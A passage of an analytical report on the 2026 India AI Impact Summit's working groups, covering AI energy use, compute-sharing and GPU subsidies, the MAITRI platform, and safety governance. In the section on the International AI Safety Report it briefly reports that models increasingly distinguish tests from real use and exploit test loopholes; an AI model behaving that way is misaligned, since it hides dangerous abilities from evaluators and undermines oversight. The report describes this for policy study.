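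India gave the group to the top civil servant in its power ministry, a practical choice, since that ministry has to find the electricity. IndiaAI's page listed only France as a partner country. The two countries had already held a policy roundtable on 7 November at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, co-chaired by France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot. Participants discussed fair access to AI infrastructure and depending less on global monopolies. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* records that the working group met at the same institute on 20 January, but it gives only the groups' general purpose and does not report the discussion.

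One of the group's related events sits awkwardly with its aims. In October 2025, Google used an official pre-summit event to announce a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. The plans included renewable energy, and a new data centre can be efficient, but the hub would still add a very large demand for electricity. IndiaAI lists the event beside a hackathon in which more than 500 teams tried to reduce AI's environmental impact. Efficiency and total consumption can rise together, because people ask for more answers when each one costs less.

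The group published guiding principles and a Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure. South Centre describes the playbook as a practical guide for policymakers, industry and people who plan power and data systems. It recommends estimating the resources AI will need before expanding it, which would be useful advice for a state government trying to attract a data centre. The playbook doesn't appear to limit energy or water use, or to require companies to publish how much they use.

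By April, India had followed up by launching a Resilient AI Challenge with partners including France and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, to encourage AI that needs fewer resources. A competition is easier to judge than a set of principles because it can produce a working system that others can test.

### Economic growth and the Global AI Impact Commons

The group on economic growth and social good worked on the "pilot-to-scale" gap, as IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* calls it. A hospital or farm ministry runs a promising trial, but nobody elsewhere adopts the tool afterwards. At its Lucknow meeting, which the ministry organised with Elets Technomedia, the group discussed the obstacles IndiaAI had named, from missing skills to weak incentives. Elets's own outlet, Elets eGov, reports that member countries and international organisations attended,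 so the meeting sounds more international than the one in Guwahati.

Its answer was the Global AI Impact Commons. The summit's success depended on the Commons more than on most of the other documents, because India had promised impact and the Commons was supposed to spread it from one country to another. South Centre describes it as a "practical platform" for adopting, replicating and scaling up successful uses of AI.

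Suppose an Indian state has a tool that helps clinics detect tuberculosis early. Three things have to happen for the Commons to work as intended.

1. Somebody lists the tool. The state, or the company that built it, writes up what the tool does, what it cost and what happened to patients. Someone else should check this account, since a government or a vendor has every reason to make a project look good.
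2. Somebody finds it. A health official in another country searches by disease or by field and gets an entry detailed enough to show whether the tool could work with that country's clinics, languages and patient records.
3. Somebody copies it. The second country obtains the software or a licence, adapts it to local data, trains staff, finds the money, and tests the tool again, because a system that worked on one population may do worse on another.

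South Centre's account explains the purpose of the library but doesn't specify who may submit a project, who verifies it or on what terms another country may reuse the software. Verification matters most, because the library is supposed to contain *successful* projects. A careful editor would reject an entry like the Indian government's own figure for gains in farm productivity, because it came without a comparison group.

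The Commons also has competition. The World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services* publishes country examples, and the bank runs an AI repository with other development banks that accepts contributions from governments and researchers. The repository's entries give the responsible institution and the project's status. One describes an Albanian system for aligning national law with EU law and lists it as fully implemented. In July 2026 Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for public servants, launched a free library called Government AI Navigator with support from Google's charitable arm. It opened with 300 projects from more than 50 countries. Users can see what worked, what failed and whom to contact to repeat a success.

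Those last two features are very useful, because a ministry that reads only about successes can't tell which conditions made them possible, and a conversation with the person who ran a project is often more useful than the write-up. Apolitical reports that 40% of public servants spend a week or more gathering evidence before they start new work, so there is probably demand for a good library. But ministries can already get one elsewhere, so the Commons would need to offer something more, such as tested software that anyone may reuse or money for the first country that adopts it.

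It's not clear that anyone uses the Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's documents, includes the inclusion alliance, the science network and both sets of guiding principles, but not the Commons. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the two playbooks, which the organisers did publish. South Centre's brief from May is stronger evidence. It links to a published text for every other group's main result but not for the Commons, and it doesn't say how many entries the Commons had or name a country that had copied a project.

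By May the Commons was probably an agreed idea with little content. Even a well-stocked Commons would mainly address scattered knowledge, only one of the four obstacles IndiaAI had identified. An official who finds a suitable tuberculosis tool still needs trained staff, compatible records and a reason to risk using it.

### What "over 100 countries" means

The Press Information Bureau said that more than 100 countries had "engaged" through the groups by 8 February.

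However, the bureau doesn't define engagement, which could mean drafting a text, sending comments or joining a 90-minute call. Seven partner countries are on record for four of the five groups above: Switzerland, Nigeria, Canada, Singapore, France, the Netherlands and Indonesia. Most of the other governments probably played a smaller role, since so few had a named one.

Those seven are still a fair mix of richer and poorer countries. Nigeria and Indonesia helped lead groups on subjects that matter a great deal to them, which gave them a larger role than only signing at the end would have.

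### How far civil society was heard

Civil society organisations had several ways to take part before the summit, but most were only indirectly connected to the drafting. They could use the web form and hold pre-summit events. IndiaAI's pages for the groups list many such events. The/Nudge Institute, an Indian non-profit, held a session on women in the AI economy in New Delhi in November. The Digital Impact Alliance ran a workshop in Cape Town on AI and public digital systems, and the Mozilla Foundation hosted one in Barcelona on teaching responsible AI with little computing power. Companies such as Google, IBM and Qualcomm held events on the same terms. The Tony Blair Institute's roundtable in London was closed to the public and had about 20 participants.

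Many organisers promised a white paper or recommendations for the summit, but it is hard to tell whether the working groups read them. For instance, the women's session in November and the women's panel in Guwahati covered much the same ground, but that could be due to influence or just a shared concern.

Some organisations wanted a more formal role. On 8 December the Global Network Initiative, the Atlantic Council and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi held a workshop in Geneva ahead of the summit (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025, *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*). At the summit, the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre ran two full days of events. They also supported travel for four dozen academics and activists, mostly from what they call the Global Majority (roughly the Global South), according to the Global Network Initiative's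 *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. More than 400 people took part across the project.

Critics thought this fell well short of real influence. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that sessions on solidarity and societal impact had never been central to the summits and had now apparently lost even the place they had. As an example of what goes wrong when civil society is absent, the essay describes governments talking about AI "sovereignty" while building critical services on closed systems they can't audit. Nobody in the room objects, and a company can then sell sovereignty as a product.

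Singh, in the Carnegie essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, sees the same summit as centring discussion on real-world impact. This conflicts less with the Brookings account than it seems to, because Brookings is concerned with who gets to challenge the groups' answers, while Singh is describing the questions on the agenda, which did include jobs, language and energy.

In response, the organisers pointed to the summit's openness and scale. They had consulted the public in June, invited ideas through the groups' pages and recognised hundreds of pre-summit events. South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, supports them, calling the summit an "inclusive, democratic space" and citing government figures of more than half a million people attending in person. This is good evidence that the summit wasn't a private meeting, but it doesn't settle the complaint about drafting,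 because a person can attend an exhibition or speak on a panel without seeing a working group's text.

The Global Network Initiative credited the organisers with bringing in a wider and more diverse group of participants. It asked future hosts to publish a timetable and all written submissions, explain how the submissions changed the final text, and let outside groups help draft the outcomes. It also asked for help with visas and travel, because many activists in Africa or Latin America cannot attend without it.

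## Affordable access to computing power, data and models

The working group on democratising AI resources had the most expensive subject of the seven. Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at India's statistics ministry, chaired it, with Egypt and Kenya as co-chairs. He had earlier run the agency behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. More than 30 countries took part, according to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a Carnegie India interview (Singh and Garg, 2026).

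By "resources" the group meant computing power, datasets, models and skilled people.

### How concentrated the resources are

In a government white paper of December 2025, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, Animesh Jain of the Principal Scientific Adviser's office argued that a handful of global firms and urban hubs hold most of what people need to build AI. w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of global data centre capacity. The 20% figure is hard to believe if "hosts" means "stores". It probably refers to data that people in India produce, much of which companies store abroad.

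Africa, with 1.8% of the world's data centres, is worse off still.

Data centre capacity is concentrated within India too. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) places practically all of it in seven urban areas, with more than a quarter in and around Mumbai (the shares are rough, as they total slightly over 100%). The supply of chips is even more concentrated. A ministry statement on the Digital India website describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country", and governments can't change that by sharing the chips they have.

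Skilled people are harder to count, but one official's impression is encouraging. According to Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026), a UN Development Programme official told a summit session that many Africans who had worked for big technology companies were moving back to the continent.

### The issue note of November 2025

India set out its approach in an issue note attached to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* working group. The meeting took place online on 6 November 2025, and governments had one more week to comment in writing. The note asked them three questions:

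1. How can international cooperation make AI resources more accessible and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure?
3. What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to models and infrastructure?

The third is largely about who pays. India used the note to give possible funders reasons to pay. It argued that if more countries had AI resources, there would be less risk from depending on a few suppliers, models would represent more of the world, and the global market for AI applications would be larger. A larger market would appeal to companies, but it is also what critics of the summit feared.

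Before the group first met, India's note proposed that AI resources could follow the example of digital public infrastructure and become "shared global Public Goods". Garg told Singh that the group had worked from the bottom up, without prior assumptions about what to include, but this seems overstated because its main idea was already in the note.

*Democratising AI* (Chandola and Sarma, 2026), a collection of essays from an Indian think tank, includes the definition of digital public infrastructure that G20 ministers agreed in 2023. It calls for systems that are secure, work together and give fair access to services across a whole society. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system. The state provides some layers and private companies build others on top, so a small payments company can reach customers of every participating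 bank without negotiating with each one.

### Whether a GPU can be a public good

Economists usually call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude anyone. A technical standard nearly fits this definition. When another bank adopts the UPI standard, the existing banks lose nothing, and the system becomes more useful to all of them.

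A GPU fails the first test because an hour spent training a crop model for Kenya can't be spent on a speech model for Tamil, so somebody has to choose between them. The state of Gujarat, which opened its own shared GPU scheme in September 2026, allocates chips by technical feasibility, availability and priority, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). This is a sensible way to ration chips, but UPI doesn't have to be rationed.

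Chips also lose their value quickly. The columnist Sahdev points out in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. A country that copied India's identity system would have running costs, but it wouldn't have to replace the system's core every few years to keep up.

Datasets and models fit the comparison much better, because people can copy them at almost no cost. India's G20 task force on digital public infrastructure seems to have recognised this. In the passage quoted in Chandola and Sarma's collection, the task force's approach to AI consists of open datasets, reusable toolkits and open models, and does not include chips.

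Even so, India doesn't treat all its data and models as public goods. Its national repository, AIKosh, had 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026, but users need permission for access, and contributors control how others use their data. By December 2025 the repository had recorded 26,000 downloads, fewer than five per dataset it then held. The builders of the 20 foundation models that the government has chosen to support keep the intellectual property, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). They can therefore keep a model closed even if taxpayers helped pay for it.

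Jain's white paper has a better version of the comparison. He recommended treating digital public infrastructure for AI as separate parts that solve particular coordination problems. Examples include common standards and a predictable way for a small university to apply for computing time. On this view, people share the system for getting access, but the chips are still scarce and someone has to buy them. Garg came close to this view at the summit. He said each resource would need its own mechanism, and he spent most of his speech on data, because compute is "perhaps something that we can acquire".

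### How India's shared pool works

Private companies own most of the GPUs that India's government offers, and they bid to supply them at an hourly rate. Officials call the lowest bid for a type of chip the L1 price. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and several smaller firms among the suppliers. The chips stay in the companies' data centres, in cities such as Mumbai, Hyderabad and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

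Users apply online through the IndiaAI Compute Portal. The government approves a project for a set number of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), and the user pays a subsidised rate to run the work remotely. This is particularly useful for a university in a smaller city, which can use a large machine without housing, cooling or repairing it.

Researchers, startups and government bodies may apply. The ministry describes the users more narrowly, as Indian startups and academia, and neither description covers universities outside India.

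Startups building national foundation models can get help on different terms, with the government supporting up to 25% of their computing costs through a mix of grants and equity, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026). For instance, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the government was set to take a 1–2% equity stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing.

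The price of GPU access is less certain than the government's publicity suggests. Officials usually give ₹65 per GPU-hour, which they describe as nearly a third of the global average, though they have also said "under ₹100". Business Standard reports that the lowest bids averaged nearly ₹115 over the first three rounds, and around ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training large models. Most likely, suppliers receive roughly ₹115 and users pay ₹65, with the government covering the difference.

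### One training run at two prices

By August 2026, the government had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours from the pool for 237 projects, an average of about 39,300 each. A startup would use close to that amount, 38,400 GPU-hours, to train a model on 64 GPUs for 25 days.

| Rate | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised average | ₹65 | ₹2.5 million |
| Average lowest bid | ₹115 | ₹4.4 million |
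| Lowest bid for an H100 | ₹140 | ₹5.4 million |
| Global rate, by the government's figure | ₹200 or more | ₹7.7 million or more |

At the subsidised price, the startup saves at least ₹5.2 million, very roughly 60,000 US dollars. A small Indian company could use that money to pay several engineers, or to fund two more attempts if the first run fails.

Both prices are averages over chips of very different speeds, so comparing them doesn't show how much an applicant would save on a given chip. An official told Business Standard that the lowest bid might be ₹57 for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X. If the Gaudi 2 took three times as long to finish the same job, the saving would disappear. An applicant would need to compare prices chip by chip to know whether the subsidy is as generous as it looks.

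### Many GPUs and too few users

The official size of India's shared GPU pool grew quickly, passing 34,000 on 30 May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). But suppliers had installed only about 17,300 when officials reviewed progress in mid-June, as Outlook Business's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports. The 34,000 figure apparently counted all the chips that companies had agreed to supply, including any that were not yet available to use.

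In January 2026 the official figure was more than 38,000 GPUs, plus 1,050 of Google's TPUs, its specialised AI chips. During the summit the mission announced that it would add another 20,000 GPUs, bringing the total to 58,000, according to Elets eGov. The pool doesn't seem to have reached that size. Garg spoke of nearly 40,000 in May, Sahdev still wrote of more than 38,000 in August, and in October an official said the latest bidding round was for 10,000 more. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore around 40,000, about the same as before the summit.

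By then the pool's problem had become underuse. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October.

The August figures fit that. If all 38,000 GPUs ran day and night, they would use up the 9.318 million approved hours in about ten days, or about three weeks if only half were running. This probably understates demand, because the government reported the 20 foundation models separately from the 237 projects, and the models' builders may use far more. Still, it is very little approved work for a pool of this size.

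One possible reason is that India is subsidising the wrong thing, as Sahdev argues. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, which found that more than 40% of the mission's budget goes to computing. Sahdev thinks competition would make computing cheaper anyway, while good data in Indian languages won't appear without public money. Another reason may be the administrative friction and weak institutions that Jain had listed as barriers alongside cost, which a lower hourly price doesn't remove. Demand may also be slow to build.

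One weakness in Sahdev's argument is that a startup training a model this year has to pay this year's prices. But the low uptake of the pool is a reason to spend more on data and people. It is also a reason for other countries to be cautious about copying it, since most have fewer AI developers than India.

The government responded by taking on more of the risk. In the new bidding round, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and hand it out as people apply, which commits it to chips that lose value quickly. At the earlier average bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour, five years of continuous use of 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the mission's budget, so the ministry presumably expects lower bids or plans to buy fewer hours.

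Officials also plan to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. Only idle chips can be shared without taking capacity from Indian users, so India could have advanced the summit's promise of access by offering those hours cheaply to researchers in Kenya or Egypt. Instead, suppliers will run an ordinary export business, charging foreign buyers commercial rates. Officials say these rates must be higher than the L1 price because the government subsidises that price. The suppliers reasonably asked for the change so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picks up.

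### The charter and MAITRI

The working group produced two things, a text and a plan for a platform.

The text is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Garg called it a "collective commitment" to improve access to data, computing power, models and talent, and said it sets out what countries need to do and what obstacles they may meet. The summit's declaration uses much weaker language. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments "take note of" the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" that respects national laws. The declaration's passage on AI resources doesn't call them public goods, although the Press Information Bureau still gave this as the group's objective six days before the summit.

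Chandrasekhar and Ávila count 91 signatories to the declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU. The charter's broad political backing consists of their acknowledgement of it, which doesn't oblige any of them to provide computing power. This must have made the charter easier for rival powers to accept.

The platform is called MAITRI, the Hindi word for friendship and an acronym for Multi-stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg described it as a bridge to datasets, tools and expertise, so that countries wouldn't have to develop everything from scratch. Governments, companies and universities would contribute what they could, and every country would be able to see what was available and how to get it. Garg told the summit session on 20 February that participation would be modular, voluntary and on a "non-commitment" basis.

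MAITRI was still a proposal at the time. IndiaAI's official list of the summit's outcomes includes the charter but not the platform. When Singh and Garg spoke in May, Garg said the next steps included designing the architecture, choosing the first uses, bringing in early partners and writing rules for governance and data sharing. He hoped for something tangible "over the next few months". He said each country would have to look at its own laws on moving data across borders, and that the details would come later.

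On funding, he said that governments, industry, philanthropic foundations and development institutions might each contribute according to their strengths, but that they still had to work out how. He said the organisers had identified some initial partners, but he did not name them or give an amount. The third question in the issue note therefore had no definite answer three months after the summit.

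India itself came closest to pledging computing power. According to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*, Krishnan, MeitY's top official, announced at the summit that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries of the Global South. This could be very valuable to a country with few chips of its own. But under the plan that officials described in October, India would sell spare capacity at commercial rates, so such a country would get no better terms than any other customer.

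Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* records that the Rockefeller Foundation and Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative, took part in a summit session on paying for fair access to computing. NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* describes speakers examining how philanthropic money and cooperation among developing countries could help, and Garg launched a working report on the subject. The session was only a discussion, though it may lead to a fund.

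Some governments may not want to depend on a shared platform at all. Beatriz Vasconcellos, who works on AI for the Brazilian government, said at the session where Garg presented MAITRI that nobody would think it reasonable to outsource an army to a country with a stronger one, yet countries outsource critical digital systems. Vasconcellos was talking mainly about technology vendors, but the point also applies to borrowed computing power, because a ministry that moves its services to Indian GPUs still depends on a foreign supplier.

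### What the digital-commons movement objects to

Chandrasekhar and Ávila, who both work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, welcomed the summit's attention to open-source AI but found no concrete commitments to it in the declaration. They are part of the digital-commons movement, which seemed likely to support the charter because its members build and defend resources that communities create and share, such as Wikipedia and open-source software.

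They contrast this with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, which require governments to change their rules so that commercial digital services and data can flow freely. These obligations help large AI companies and are binding, while the promises to share AI resources are voluntary. This is their most persuasive point, because it compares commitments that the same governments were willing to sign.

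They also warn of "openwashing", by which they mean using the language of openness to make a closed and extractive industry look public-spirited. A small country might pay to collect recordings in a local language and publish them in good faith. A large AI company could then train a closed model on the recordings for free and sell the model to that country. MAITRI could make this easier because it is meant to show everyone what datasets exist and how to get them.

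Their proposed remedy is to give communities a say in how others use what they have made, and a share of its value. New kinds of licence, for example, require anyone who reuses a dataset to contribute money or infrastructure in return. A poor university may struggle to meet conditions that a company could meet easily, unless the licence treats the two differently. India's stake in Sarvam shows that a government can ask for something back when it provides computing power. MAITRI's organisers could make a similar demand of companies that use its datasets, but in May they had not yet written the rules.

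## Safe and trusted AI in the preparations

India also wanted countries to share the means of checking AI systems, which was most of what the organisers meant by "safe and trusted AI". MeitY's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) lists fairness, accountability and misuse as the ministry's concerns, and says it wanted AI grounded in "transparency, reliability, and public trust". Governments at Bletchley Park had worried instead about the severe harm that the most capable models might cause through misuse or loss of control.

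The two concerns call for different tests, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. Suppose a hospital wants a health chatbot for Tamil speakers. To check whether it is safe in the organisers' sense, a tester asks it the questions patients ask, in the dialects they speak, and counts the wrong or insulting answers. A tester looking for the dangers discussed at Bletchley tries to get a powerful model to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice build a biological weapon.

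Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group on safe AI, regards trust as broader than safety. In a Carnegie India interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he argued that AI should be safe and that people should be able to see that it is. He also counts some job losses as a safety issue, because he doesn't think AI is ready to do a job mostly by itself. This is a reasonable way to think about a public service, but the definition is so wide that almost any session at the summit could count as one on safety.

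### The working group and the Chennai conclave

Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras in Chennai, chaired the group with Brazil and Japan. Its members were countries and international organisations, not companies. Ravindran recalled that the three chairs disagreed only about mechanisms and wording, never about the substance of the documents, and that all three thought regulation should not stifle the use of AI.

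The Brazilian government was trying to bring development and sovereignty into the idea of safety, according to slides from Data Privacy Brasil's *Civil society open meeting* (2026), held on 6 February. Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research group, supported a similar change, which it called "sociotechnical safety". On this view, safety work should deal with structural harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, at every stage of an AI system's life, as well as with extreme events. A benefits system that wrongly rejects poor applicants would be unsafe even if it worked as its supplier intended.

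The group's best-documented meeting was a conclave at IIT Madras on 10 and 11 December 2025. The programme, published in *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) by the university's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), covered two proposals. One was an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of datasets, tests, tools and good practice. The other was guidance to help governments turn AI principles into working rules.

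Each proposal had a public panel and a closed roundtable for about 20 people in the room, with others online. The panel on the Commons came before the roundtable, so participants could discuss what the speakers had said. The panel on the governance guidance began after the roundtable had ended.

Companies took part in the public sessions. The provisional list of panellists included people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and Indian researchers. Peter Mattson, who founded MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared tests for AI, gave a keynote by video. Ravindran later cited the consortium as proof that rival companies can cooperate on such work.

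Mohammed Safirulla, an IndiaAI official, told the conclave that its discussions would contribute to the leaders' declaration, according to IIT Madras (2025). He also said that the seven working groups had experts from 112 "countries and international organisations". The "more than 100 countries" in the summit's later publicity may therefore have included some organisations.

This group probably also held the Chennai meeting of 10 January 2026, since Ravindran works in the city and the group had met there a month earlier.

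Civil society groups found it hard to join the process. Data Privacy Brasil complained that there was no formal way to take part, that access depended on informal contacts, and that nobody had explained how outside comments would affect the declaration. It also reported that the draft governance guidance mentioned "red lines", things that AI developers or users should never do.

### India's guidelines and the techno-legal approach

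India had settled its domestic position a month before the conclave, when MeitY published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Ravindran had led the drafting committee. The guidelines, which are not a law, combine voluntary measures with what the foreword calls a "techno-legal framework", and build on India's digital public infrastructure.

The government's main principle was "Do No Harm", according to a press release from MeitY (2025). The release also promoted sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under supervision. The guidelines contain seven principles, also called sutras. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, explains one of them, "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability", as secure and robust systems that can withstand shocks and do little environmental damage.

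Three new bodies were to carry this out: an AI Governance Group, a committee of technology and policy experts, and an AI Safety Institute for technical testing and research. In February the Press Information Bureau described the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", though the ministry had published them three months earlier.

In a techno-legal system, the law sets a requirement and software does part of the work of enforcing it. An ordinary law against deceptive deepfakes forbids people to publish them and leaves the police to find the culprits. A techno-legal version would also build a check into the systems that make and distribute the videos. Labelling could work like this:

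1. The company whose model makes a video adds a mark to it. This can be a signed record in the file that lists the tool and any later edits, or a watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that software can find and people don't notice.
2. A user uploads the video, and the platform's software looks for the mark.
3. If the software finds one, the platform tells viewers that AI made the video.
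4. A regulator uploads marked videos from time to time and counts how many the platform labels.

The advantage is scale. The regulator checks a few hundred samples and doesn't have to judge millions of videos one by one.

The marks are fragile. Filming the screen loses the signed record, heavy compression can damage a watermark, and a person running an open model on a home computer can often switch the marking off. When the marks are missing, platforms can use detectors, which estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, but these miss some fakes and flag some genuine recordings. A detector trained mainly on English speech may do worse on Tamil. Labelling therefore works best with people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, and viewers who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than before.

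Ravindran accepts the general point. He told Singh that the technology isn't good enough yet, which is why the guidelines also rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and ways to report incidents. He also said the guidelines are as much about enabling AI as about regulating it.

Labels also do not affect whether a model can plan a cyberattack. To address that risk, a techno-legal system would need tests before release and safeguards inside the model, which only the developer or a well-equipped institute can provide. India's institute was new, and foreign companies owned the most capable models.

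### The second International AI Safety Report

In the first week of February 2026, about two weeks before the summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which deals with the severe risks. It is the second full edition of the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies.

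Their findings on severe risk were worrying:

- **Biological weapons.** Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** Companies' security teams found criminals and groups linked to states using AI in real operations.
- **Testing.** Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.
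- **Company safeguards.** Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

The finding on testing complicates every approach to safety, including India's, because a library of tests is less useful if models behave better when they recognise a test. Developers can also train their models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes the results less reliable.

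Bengio and colleagues call the policy problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The report's figures were soon out of date. It estimated that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, and by June Singh was asking Ravindran about models that could find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

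The new edition was also narrower than the first. It concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would cover broader concerns. This brought the series' scientific report closer to the original purpose of Bletchley, even as the summit moved further from it. Ravindran recommended the previous edition and said he disagreed with many things in the new one, but did not say which.

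India backed the report, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the summit, wrote one of its forewords. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain steps if a model reaches a given level of danger. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions. The declaration his ministry was then negotiating included none of the thresholds he mentioned.

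The United States declined to back the report, as Bengio confirmed, though it had supported the first edition. Bengio and colleagues say on his website that 29 countries, including China and India, each nominated a member of the advisory panel, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. American researchers still helped to write the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it, so the refusal probably did little harm to the science. Backing the report would not have committed the United States to anything, which suggests that the administration objected to the subject or to the international process.

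### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

The working group finished a framework for the Commons and a guidance note on AI governance. By then the "AI Safety Commons" of the Chennai conclave had become the "Trusted AI Commons".

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a policy research centre in Kerala, gives the fullest outside account of the framework. The framework is based on the observation that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but often lack the resources and institutions to apply them. It would provide an open collection of tests, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. Countries could take what they needed and adapt it to their own laws.

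CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check an AI system for fairness before buying it. If the system ranks applicants for welfare payments, officials could take a shared test from the Commons, replace the names and languages with local ones, and run it to compare how often the system wrongly rejects people from different groups. A ministry that found a large gap could ask the supplier to fix it or buy from someone else. At present many ministries can rely only on the supplier's claims. The ministry would still need someone able to run the test, and the Commons can't force a supplier to cooperate.

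CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by the end of February. The countries included Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. The United States had not endorsed it, but did accept the declaration, in which governments "recognize the development of" the Commons and call it voluntary and non-binding.

Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough funding to develop tests itself, so at first it would only collect other people's work and make it easier to find. By June his team had begun gathering material and expected to announce the repository soon. He said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, but he didn't mention any contributions from them.

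The OECD was already doing part of this work through its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI planned to expand that catalogue and contribute to the Indian project, according to the summit statement from GPAI (2026). The Commons will be worth having if it fills gaps in the catalogue, especially with tests for languages and conditions that developers in rich countries overlook, rather than listing the same English-language tools again.

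The guidance note also has the support of 22 countries. It lists the issues a national AI policy should address, including training, access to computing power and regulation, and lets each government decide how to address them. Ravindran said almost none of its supporters would have accepted a more prescriptive text. He didn't mention the red lines that Data Privacy Brasil had seen in the draft when he described the note, but that doesn't prove the group removed them.

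In December the ministry called for frameworks that were "scalable, enforceable, and suited to diverse global contexts". The Commons and the note may be scalable and suited to diverse contexts, but neither is enforceable.

### How "safety" disappeared from the declaration

In the essay collection that Nidhi Singh introduced for Carnegie India, Tejas Bharadwaj counts references to AI safety in the main declaration of each summit. There were 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi.

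The relevant part of the New Delhi text is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI". In it, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". The words "risk" and "harm" don't appear anywhere in the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

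The change came before the leaders arrived. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already had the new heading, with the same passage under it as in the final text. The draft also used the name Trusted AI Commons, while the Brazilian slides from four days earlier still used AI Safety Commons. The slides may just have been out of date.

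Safety was a principle in India's own guidelines and part of the names of its new institute and the working group, so India probably didn't drop the word out of dislike. The drafters most likely wanted an American signature. The United States had refused to sign in Paris and had since replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, reminded the New Delhi audience that Vice President Vance had sought in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". "Security" also suited Britain, which had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. None of the governments has confirmed this account, and Bharadwaj says only that India did not push for the word.

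If that is what happened, India gave up a word to get the United States, Britain and China to agree to the same text. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much effect the word had.

### Whether the series abandoned its purpose

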